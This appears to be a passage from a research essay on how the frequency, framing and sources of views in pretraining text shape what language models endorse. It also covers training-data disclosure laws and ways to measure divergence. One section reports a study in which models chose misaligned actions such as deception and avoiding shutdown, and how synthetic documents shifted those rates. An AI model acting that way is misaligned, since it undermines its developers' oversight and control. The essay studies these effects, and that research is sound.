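| Names compared | Wikipedia page views | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| The rare half | 0.101 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| The common half | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

The correlation of 0.795 is high largely because the names come from the two extremes of frequency. A model that ranked every common name above every rare one, but ordered the names within each half at random, would have a correlation of 0.75. Within each half, exposure predicts rank much less well.

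Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the judgments follow exposure more than real-world popularity. They report that the larger model's ranking correlates more strongly with exposure than Wikipedia page views do. But they don't report how strongly the judgments correlate with page views, which is also needed to tell whether the judgments follow exposure or popularity. Famous people get more coverage, so a model that had learned who was famous from what the text said about them would also produce a ranking close to exposure.

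Judging that something is popular is also different from endorsing it. A model could rank a dictator above a nurse for popularity and still condemn him. The question "which of these is more popular?" is nearly a question about frequency, so exposure should help a model answer it. The study lists claims and topics among its directions for future work.

The frequency of a term can still influence a model's answers to questions that aren't about frequency. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus behind an earlier Olmo model. The counts had a correlation of 0.62 with land area (both on logarithmic scales), so a model could often pick the larger of two countries by picking the one mentioned more often in its training data. A similar shortcut may affect judgments of value. In *Reward Model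 Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, each score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models overvalued more frequent tokens.

### Frequency in which context?

A model learns what tends to follow in each of the many situations in its corpus. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied this with food and clothing in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had OLMo-7B complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures, 300 times per culture and topic. For every item the model produced, they searched Dolma for documents that mentioned the item and the culture close together and were mainly about that culture.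 They counted the association as memorised if the culture's share of the item's documents was far higher than other cultures' shares.

By this test, 46 percent of the food items and 26 percent of the clothing items came from memorised associations. Cultures that appear more often in Dolma had more of these associations, and some rare cultures had none. In other cases, the model produced an item it had learned for another culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. It also produced some very frequent items, such as T-shirts, for more than half of the cultures.

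So an item's overall frequency can override its frequency in the relevant context. If the same is true of opinions, a model asked what Koreans think about a policy may give a view that is common in English text but rare in Korea. But the prompts asked the model to guess what a neighbour eats or wears, so the study is evidence about how the model describes people, not about which views it endorses.

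Ignoring context can also make a model look more biased than its data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the images Stable Diffusion generates with the captioned images it was trained on. The model seemed to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation considerably, but the captions often stated a person's gender and the researchers' prompts did not. Once the researchers accounted for such differences, the exaggeration shrank drastically.

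A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 40 of 100 training pictures of engineers show women. The captions mention gender for 30 of the 40 women but only 20 of the 60 men, perhaps because people remark on what they find unusual. That leaves 50 pictures whose captions mention no gender, and 10 of them show women. A model that matched its data perfectly would respond to the prompt "an engineer" with women 20 percent of the time. It would appear to have halved the share of women, which is 40 percent across all the pictures.

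The problem with Stable Diffusion, an image model, also occurs with text. Most people who blog about a car-free street have strong views, whereas a question to an assistant resembles a forum question or a request for advice. An analyst who compares the model's answer with the average over all documents may mistake a difference in context for a difference in opinion.

### Changing the text and retraining

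In an early study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) traced political bias from pretraining text into models and the tools built from them. They measured models' leanings on social and economic scales, then tested hate speech and misinformation detectors built from those models. They found that the models' leanings reinforced the polarisation in their training text and affected what the detectors flagged.

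Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text after a filter removed about 9 percent of it, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

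The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it put the AI's interests ahead of its developers' interests, for example by using deception or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
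|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The text clearly affected the models' choices, but the size of the effect didn't match the amount of text. The two models with added documents each received about 2,800 for each covered question. Good examples cut misaligned choices by 36 points, while bad ones raised them by only 6 points, and not at all in other situations. A model choosing at random would also score about 50 percent, since the researchers averaged over both orders of the two answers. So after thousands of documents in which AIs took the misaligned action, the model was roughly indifferent between the two answers. If frequency alone determined its answers, it should have picked the misaligned action most of the time.

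The filter also removed a lot of neutral writing about AI, so the drop from 45 to 31 percent could partly reflect the model having less training text about what AI systems do, rather than the changed balance between good and bad portrayals.

Tice and colleagues could do only one run of each model, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Their documents describe how AI systems act, and a model that is told it is an AI can apply these descriptions directly to itself. A human opinion about migration or car-free streets is less directly connected to the assistant, so the opinion's frequency may matter less.

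### Claims marked as untrue

To predict endorsement from frequency, an analyst must also know which appearances of a view to count. A model may not learn to distinguish views that writers endorse from views they report, rebut or give to fictional characters.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on documents based on invented claims. One set described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In one version, strongly worded notices before and after each document warned that the contents were untrue. Penman then asked the model about the claims and recorded how often it treated them as false.

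| Subject of the documents | Treated as false, no warnings | Treated as false, with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

With warnings, the average is about 9 percent, no better than without them. The 30 percent figure for the dentist has a margin of error of 20 points, so the warnings probably didn't make matters worse. Models easily interpret such notices in a prompt, but fail to when they are trained on the documents. This failure isn't limited to facts. Penman cites earlier research in which a model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden misbehaved nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

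If pretraining also works this way, the count that best predicts a model's views differs from the count that best describes the views of the corpus's writers. In the earlier example of view V, the raw count showed a majority in favour, but most of the writers who took a side rejected it. A model that ignored framing would learn from all the statements in the raw count and might favour V.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Penman fine-tuned a finished model on a narrow set of documents rather than pretraining one. The notices at the start and end of each document are also short compared with the text that repeats the claim, and Penman suggests this may be partly why models ignore them. A rebuttal that contests a view line by line could have quite a different effect.

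A count of explicit statements of a belief would also miss people's reactions to situations, which can teach a model the beliefs behind them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on such reactions shifted six models by 14 to 23 points towards the underlying beliefs. Excluding test items that resembled the training situations barely changed the shift.

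### Learning which sources to trust

Penman's result is surprising because earlier experiments found that models do learn whom to believe. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on two invented news outlets' contradictory descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, further unattributed text showed which outlet was right. They then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had seen only the two conflicting descriptions.

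| How often the better outlet had been right | How often the model repeated its description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% (neither was better) | 60% |

The rival descriptions were equally frequent, so frequency can't explain the model's choice. The experiment tested only whether the model repeated the right description. Berglund and colleagues also tried having the model act on that description, but the early results were inconclusive.

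In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) used random strings of letters in place of outlet names. In a first round of training, one string always introduced correct statements about who a made-up name referred to, and another always introduced wrong ones. In a second round, the model learned more from new statements introduced by the reliable string than from those introduced by the unreliable one. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it also appeared in models trained from scratch. The researchers could not explain why, on one test, statements with a completely new string did better than those with the reliable one.

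These results may differ from Penman's because the markers differed in how much they helped the model predict other text. In the source experiments, a model that tracked which sources were reliable could better predict other training text, such as the answers to questions. In Penman's training data, a warning that a document was fictional helped to predict almost nothing else. A web corpus falls between these cases. It contains plenty of accurate Olympic results that contradict the Sheeran story, but few texts that would show whether a novelist agreed with her mill owner.

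Repeating a claim may also outweigh the credibility of its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information in their prompts. The models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. It is unknown whether repetition has the same effect during pretraining.

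### Which speaker the question brings out

Even a model that has learned exactly how common each view is must still produce an answer in a particular context, and the context makes some kinds of speaker more likely than others. If *k* stands for a kind of speaker, then

P(view | question) = Σ P(*k* | question) × P(view | *k*)

The corpus share is the same sum with each speaker's share of the text in place of P(*k* | question). Suppose campaigners wrote 80 percent of the text about the closure, and 70 percent of their text supports it. Council officials answering residents' questions wrote the other 20 percent, and 10 percent of their text supports it. The corpus share in favor of the closure is then 58 percent. But a polite question to an assistant may read much more like a question to an official. If the model gives officials a weight of 90 percent, only 16 percent of its answers will support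 the closure, even though it has learned the corpus perfectly.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to control which speaker the assistant becomes. They inserted short first-person comments, which another model wrote according to a list of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. A special marker introduced each comment and, later, the assistant's replies in post-training. The assistants followed the listed values better than models trained without the comments. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the voice in the comments. The comments were just as frequent, but the assistant had a weaker connection to their speaker.

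A document's effect also depends on when the model sees it in training, which a simple count ignores, but the evidence conflicts on how. Minder and colleagues trained some models on the comments throughout pretraining and others on the same comments only near the end. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the models that saw them throughout made more aligned choices, and their advantage grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of good behaviour in the last 1 percent of base-model training worked almost as well as adding ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the misaligned share was 15 percent with the late examples and 13 percent with examples throughout.

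### What post-training keeps

Post-training changes the probabilities that pretraining produced, but it starts from them. In the standard theory of training with a reward model,

probability after ∝ probability before × *e*^(*β* × reward)

where *β* sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a base model supports closure in 63 percent of its answers, opposes it in 27 percent and gives both sides in 10 percent. If the reward multiplies the weight of balanced answers by 50 and treats the two sides alike, the shares become 11, 5 and 85 percent. The assistant now rarely endorses anything, so the frequency of the view in the corpus no longer predicts its usual answer. Yet among the few answers that take a side, support still leads by seven to three.

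The reward can also reflect pretraining, since developers build reward models from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. More generally, the Llama-based models favoured words about achievement and ability, and the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities the base models assign to words.

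This is good evidence that differences between base models survive post-training, but it doesn't show that those differences come from how often views appear in the training data. The corpora behind Llama and Gemma are undisclosed, so outsiders can't check whether Llama's contains more praise of freedom.

Post-training can reverse the effect of examples in the training data. After identical post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues had trained with added examples of bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The benefit of adding good examples lasted through post-training. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent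 for the ordinary model.

### How the question is worded

The measured link between frequency and endorsement also depends on the test. Many tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, which gives lower scores to views that people express in many ways. Suppose half of the text on the closure uses one slogan in favour, and the other half opposes it in ten equally common wordings. A model that matched these frequencies would give the slogan a probability of 50 percent and each opposing sentence 5 percent. A test that compared the slogan with any one of those sentences would find the slogan ten times as likely, although the two views are equally frequent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers. An analyst of opinions could add up the probabilities of the wordings on each side, or let the model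 answer freely and then label the stance.

Some multiple-choice letters are more common than others in training text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* found "a)" more often in the Pile than the other options, and "c)" about twice as often as "d)". A model with no clear view may therefore favour whichever position the analyst lists first. Reversing the order of the options for half of the questions cancels out this bias.

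The question format can change how strongly a model's answers correlate with exposure, even when the model, corpus and subject stay the same. When Mozafari and colleagues had the smaller Olmo model rate each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000 instead of comparing pairs, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.61.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out when frequency predicts endorsement, researchers would have to vary frequency, framing and source independently in models trained from scratch. No published study appears to have done this. *Layer of Truth* (2025) varied the share of false claims from 10 to 100 percent, but it started with a pretrained model. Tice and colleagues trained from scratch but did not vary the framing or the source.

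The researchers could invent about 1,200 local disputes, such as whether a fictional island should replace its ferry with a bridge. Nothing else in the corpus would bear on them, and neither side should have an obvious advantage. They would then assign each dispute at random to one combination of these settings:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the documents state the case for the change, and the rest the case against |
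| Framing | The writers endorse the case they state, report it, rebut it or give it to a fictional character |
| Source | The outlet behind the case for the change is more reliable than the other side's, less reliable or equally reliable |

That makes 60 combinations with 20 disputes each. The researchers would establish each outlet's reliability through factual claims elsewhere in the corpus, because an outlet can't be right or wrong about a preference. At 1,000 documents per dispute and 400 tokens per document, the added text would total 480 million tokens, about 0.1 percent of a corpus of 500 billion. One model could learn all 1,200 disputes, so the experiment would need only a few training runs, with the disputes reassigned to different combinations each time. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Spreading the documents evenly through training would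 keep timing from distorting the results.

The framings make the experiment informative because they lead to different predictions. If 70 percent of the documents state the case for the change and the sources are equally reliable, the model should support the change this often:

| Framing | If only frequency matters | If the model also learns the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 70% | 70% |
| Reported or fictional | 70% | 50% |
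| Rebutted | 70% | 30% |

The researchers would put every dispute to both the base model and the post-trained assistant, using several wordings and several kinds of speaker. They would count only the answers that take a side. Comparing the two stages would show how much post-training weakens the link between a view's frequency and the model's endorsement of it.

If the model's answers matched the middle column, an analyst could predict which views it endorses by counting every statement of a view, including quotations and villains' speeches. If they matched the last column, the analyst would need to count stances instead, treating a rebuttal as a stance against the view. And if the answers usually agreed with the more reliable outlet even when it supplied 10 percent of the documents, the analyst would need to weight each document by its source for either count to predict the model well.

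## Estimating when the corpus is undisclosed

The audits of stance described so far used corpora that outsiders can search. But most people use assistants whose developers keep the training text secret, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An analyst who wants to know what views that text contains must rely on short public documents, clues in the models and open corpora that may resemble the secret ones.

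### What developers now publish

In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no European Union summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. All three companies have since published some. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that the group thinks need a summary but for which it found none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

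The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | None |
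| Websites crawled | Types only, such as "community and general-interest sites" | Types only, such as reference and mathematics sites | Types only, such as educational and government sites |
| Languages | Many, with "strong English coverage" | Seven named as examples | Like the internet in general |
| Other human text | Private datasets, users' chats, work by hired professionals | Licensed and private datasets, users' chats, physical texts | Private datasets, users' chats |
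| Synthetic text | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models | From unnamed models, some of them unreleased | From Gemini 3 models, and possibly internal ones |

OpenAI and Anthropic both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. That is the top band on the form, so corpora of 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would be reported the same way. None of the three summaries gives any source's share of the text or the number of training passes over it.

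Nobody could estimate stances from these documents. "Community and general-interest sites" could include both the resident's blog and her neighbour's rebuttal. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had named the sites it crawls, although the form asks about them, and most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. An analyst who knew the version would still know only which pages the developer started with. For Olmo 3, fewer than 2 percent of the crawled documents reached the final mix.

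The lab grades each summary for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 got a D+ and Gemini 3 Pro a C, while two small developers, Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A+. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. They are surely right about the effort, but a developer that trains on open data gives away much less by describing it.

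The latest broad comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), came out in December 2025, before most of these summaries. Companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, added new ones and scored companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

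### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, public summaries of training content must be "sufficiently detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its form a "common minimal baseline". Developers use the form to report the size range of each type of data, the large public datasets they used, the most relevant domains they crawled, and whether they used licensed, private, user or synthetic data. The form has no field for the proportions of the mixture.

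The duty began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, but will not audit the content itself. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that by 1 September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than thirty companies, on safety and copyright together. Some of those companies had published no summary. Ignoring a request can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

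California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 (Goodwin, 2026). Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, any cleaning or other processing, the collection period and any use of synthetic data (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). They may give the number of data points in general ranges. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026), and the law firm Jones Walker notes that the law has no enforcement provision of its own. A developer could comply fully without revealing anything about the balance of opinion in its text.

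xAI sued to block the law in December 2025 and failed to get a preliminary injunction in March 2026. It appealed, and the judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not ruled by 28 November.

### Why developers keep the text secret

In its lawsuit, xAI argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It added that developers spend a great deal of time and money finding good data (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). The argument has some force for data mixtures and filters, which a rival could easily copy. But in refusing the injunction, the judge said that xAI had relied on generalisations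 and hypotheticals (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

Blankvoort and colleagues add that developers want to avoid liability. A company that names a website gives the site's owner a reason to sue. Reddit has sued Anthropic, alleging that it scraped users' comments. The lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries.

xAI also complained that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints by targeting the data that goes into them. The judge found nothing in the statute to suggest this. Still, the complaint takes for granted that training text shapes a model's views.

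None of these reasons for withholding a corpus is a strong objection to publishing a count of the stances in it. A developer could run a public classifier over its corpus and release the number of documents for and against each of a hundred positions. The totals would not reveal any document or website, and would reveal very little about the data mixture. Outsiders would have to trust the totals unless the developer let an auditor run the classifier on the developer's machines.

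### Clues in the model

A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, holds some information about the languages in the training data. Most developers build one by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore records which pairs were most common.

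Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from that order. Suppose one pair occurs 20 times per thousand characters of English and 5 times in Spanish, while another occurs 8 times in English and 26 times in Spanish. If the tokenizer merged the first pair before the second, the English share *e* of the sample must satisfy

20*e* + 5(1 − *e*) ≥ 8*e* + 26(1 − *e*)

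which means that *e* is at least 64 percent. Thousands of later merges supply further limits, some of them from above, and an optimisation program finds the mixture that fits them best. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39 percent of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60 percent of the text behind GPT-3.5's was computer code.

These figures describe the sample that the developer used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text that trained the model. Developers also reuse tokenizers, sometimes for several generations of models. The method can't measure stance, because supporters and opponents of a car-free street use nearly the same letter pairs. If support differs between languages, the method is most useful for correcting the language mix of an open corpus before using that corpus as a substitute for the undisclosed one.

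Memorised passages, such as the Chinese state media phrases that Waight and colleagues tested, are better evidence about particular texts. If a model completes a long passage exactly, the passage was almost certainly in the training data, though possibly as a quotation on another page. A failure to complete it shows very little, since models memorise only a small part of their training data and developers train assistants not to reproduce protected text. Models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in the data, so a tally of memorised passages would be full of slogans and press releases and miss the resident's post.

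A membership test checks whether a model was trained on a given text, even if the model cannot recite it. The analyst usually measures how well the model predicts the text and takes an unusually good prediction as a sign that the text was in the training data. This requires the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several membership inference tests on models trained on the Pile, so that they could check the answers. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. One reason is that a single pass over a document leaves little trace among billions of others. Another is that documents outside the corpus often share long passages with documents inside it. Some tests had seemed to work in earlier research because they detected that the included texts were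 older than the excluded ones.

In principle, even a weak test could estimate what share of a large group of pages the developer used, with the usual correction for an imperfect classifier. Suppose a test flags 55 percent of the pages in the training data and 45 percent of those outside it. If it flags 51 percent of a set of posts in favour of closing the high street, the estimated share in the training data is (0.51 − 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.45), or 60 percent. But the test may wrongly flag more of these posts if supporters repeat a slogan that any model can easily predict. If it flags 47 percent of the excluded posts instead of 45, the estimate falls to 50 percent. To measure these error rates, the analyst needs pages known to be in the corpus and similar pages known to be outside it, which an undisclosed corpus doesn't provide.

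### Open corpora as stand-ins

Since none of these clues measures stance, analysts mostly fall back on an open corpus such as Dolma. To treat the views in it as those in a commercial corpus, they have to assume the following:

1. Open corpora have similar stances.
2. Commercial corpora draw on much of the same crawl.
3. Commercial filters leave the balance of stances in that crawl roughly as it was in the open corpora.
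4. The text from outside the crawl is too small a share, or too similar, to change the result.
5. Repeated passes over some documents do not favour either side.

Open corpora lean the same way on political questions, though shared sources and classifiers may exaggerate the similarity. Commercial corpora probably overlap with them, since OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source, but the extent of the overlap is unknown. Both companies also run their own crawlers, which may have collected more text than they took from Common Crawl, and many site owners block one company's crawler but allow another's.

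The assumption about filters is only partly true. Even among open corpora, the strength of a lean can differ by a factor of two. Suppose Dolma shows 64 percent support for a policy, a direction of 0.28. A commercial corpus would show 57 percent support if its direction were half as large and 78 percent if it were twice as large.

The weakest assumption concerns text from outside the crawl. Outsiders don't know how much of any GPT, Claude or Gemini model's training text came from web pages. Licensed newspapers and printed books probably argue for positions more often than an average web page does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use synthetic text, which may carry the leanings of the model that generated it. Outsiders also can't see which documents the developer repeated during training.

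A stand-in is therefore reasonable evidence of which side is ahead on a question where every open corpus shows a large lead, but poor evidence for any exact percentage. Analysts could test a stand-in by checking whether the commercial model's answers match it, as GPT-4o's matched Dolma in Xu and colleagues' study. That test would be circular if the estimate is meant to show whether the model's views match its corpus.

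### Bounds instead of a guess

An analyst who can't justify a guess about the unseen text can still report a range, an approach that economists call partial identification. Let *k* be the share of the corpus that the analyst has seen and *s* the support in that part. In the unseen part, support could be anything from zero to 100 percent, so

*ks* ≤ total support ≤ *ks* + (1 − *k*)

If the analyst has seen 70 percent of a corpus and found 64 percent support in that part, total support lies between 0.7 × 0.64 = 45 percent and 0.45 + 0.30 = 75 percent. The range is always as wide as the unseen share, so labelling the visible documents more accurately can move it but can't narrow it.

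Strictly, *k* has to be a share of the text that takes a side, weighted in the same way as the target quantity. The range above assumes that the unseen text takes a side as often as the rest and that training passed over everything equally often. Other assumptions change the range a great deal:

| Assumption about the unseen 30 percent | Total support |
|---|---|
| None about its support | 45–75% |
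| Its support is between 40 and 80 percent | 57–69% |
| Its support is within 10 points of the visible text's | 61–67% |
| It takes a side a quarter as often as the visible text | 58–67% |
| It takes a side four times as often | 24–87% |
| Training passes over it twice and over the rest once | 34–81% |

The last three rows apply whichever side the unseen text favors. The range is narrow if that text is mostly code and mathematics, which hardly matter to a question about car-free streets. If it is mostly newspaper commentary, it could outweigh everything the analyst has read.

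Samples can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose a third of the unseen text, or 10 percent of the corpus, comes from newspapers whose archives the analyst can search, and a sample of their articles shows 50 percent support. The range then shrinks to between 50 and 70 percent. Sampling could also help with synthetic text, because OpenAI's summary lists three of the models that generated it. An analyst could label text that those models write about the policy, though the developer's prompts may have led to quite different text.

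An analyst can also work out what the unseen text would have to contain to overturn a conclusion. If 70 percent of the corpus is visible and support for a policy in that part is 64 percent, the whole corpus has majority support unless support in the unseen part is below (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.64) / 0.30, or about 17 percent. Readers can then judge whether support that low is plausible. With no assumption about the unseen text, the analyst would need to have seen more than 78 percent of the corpus, at the same level of support, to be sure of a majority.

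For the leading commercial models, the visible share *k* is unknown. If it were 50 percent, the same 64 percent support would give a range of 32 to 82 percent, and if it were 90 percent, a range of 58 to 68 percent. An analyst who knows that a developer used Common Crawl still can't determine *k*, because they haven't seen which pages the developer kept. The developer could narrow the range considerably by publishing the share of training tokens from each source, with repeats counted, along with a random sample of the documents.

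## Using the estimate to judge whether a model has diverged

Suppose 46 percent of a country's adults want towns to close their high streets to cars, and an assistant supports closure in 75 percent of the answers in which it takes a side. Whether the assistant has diverged, and by how much, depends on what an analyst compares it with. Three more figures describe the stages between the adults' preferences and the assistant's answers.

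| Whose support | Share | Change | What the change reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 46% | | |
| People who write publicly about it | 58% | +12 | Who chooses to write |
| Corpus | 64% | +6 | Prolific authors, crawling, filtering and repeats |
| Base model | 66% | +2 | What pretraining learned from the text |
| Assistant | 75% | +9 | Post-training |

The changes add up to 29 points. A critic who measures from the population is right that the model diverges by 29 points, and a developer who measures from the corpus is right that training added 11. But the developer is also partly responsible for the change before training, because the developer chose the filters and the repeats.

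Changes can also cancel out. If post-training had cut support from 66 to 48 percent, the assistant would be within 2 points of the population despite an 18-point shift.

The base model's figure is the hardest to trust, because base models often ignore the question. Suppose a fifth of its answers are random, split evenly between the two sides, and the rest support closure 70 percent of the time. Its measured support is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 percent. Pretraining would have added 6 points and post-training 5, but an analyst using the measured figure would calculate 2 and 9. The total is 11 points either way, so the analyst can be fairly sure that training shifted a view without knowing which stage did it.

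No published study appears to have measured all five figures for the same question. Xu and colleagues come closest, with figures for the public, the corpus and the assistant.

### Correlation is not distance

The correlations in the audits of open corpora don't measure how far apart a model and its text are. Suppose support for three policies is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a corpus and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in a model. Each model figure is twice the corpus figure plus 0.3, so the correlation is 1. Yet the figures differ by 50 points on average, and two of the policies have majority support in the model but minority support in the corpus. The correlation can also be low when the figures are close. If the corpus figures are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and the model's are 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, the correlation is −1, but the two never differ by more than 2 points.

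Real training data show the same problem. Ceron and colleagues also counted stances in the data behind Olmo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. Across the eight policies, the stances in its pretraining text and in its post-training example answers correlate at 0.93. But on the policy of a liberal society, 79 percent of the pretraining documents that take a side are in favour, compared with 97 percent of the example answers. The average difference over all eight policies is 0.30 on the scale from −1 to 1, or 15 percentage points of support. Recoding the scores so that a positive score always means a left-leaning stance lowers the correlation to 0.45 but leaves the average difference unchanged.

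Correlation has the advantage of working with scores in different units, whereas an analyst who wants a distance has to put both sets of scores on the same scale first.

### A distance for graded answers

When a question has only two answers, the distance is just the difference between two percentages. Surveys often offer more, such as "strongly support", "support", "oppose" and "strongly oppose". For these, opinion studies often use the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps it moves. With *N* ordered options, it is

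*W* = Σ |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)|, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1

where *F*(*k*) and *G*(*k*) are the shares of each side's answers that fall in the first *k* options. Dividing by *N* − 1 gives a number between 0 and 1.

| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 10% | 54% | 26% | 10% |
| Model | 54% | 10% | 10% | 26% |

Total support is 64 percent in both rows, so comparing those totals shows no gap. The running totals are 0.10, 0.64 and 0.90 for the corpus and 0.54, 0.64 and 0.74 for the model. The distance is 0.44 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.60, or 0.20 after dividing by 3. It is above zero because the model's answers are much more extreme.

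The measure also accounts for the order of the answer options. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, give the example of a question to which everyone answers "a great deal". Measures that ignore order give the same score to a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all", although the first is nearly right and the second is as wrong as it can be.

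Using this distance, Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback were further from the US public than base models were. One of the tuned models gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Those models are now several generations old, but *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in newer ones. It compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. Each model answered as if it were a respondent, sometimes one with a stated party, ideology, income or religion.

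| Model | Base: distance from respondents | Post-trained: distance from respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 |
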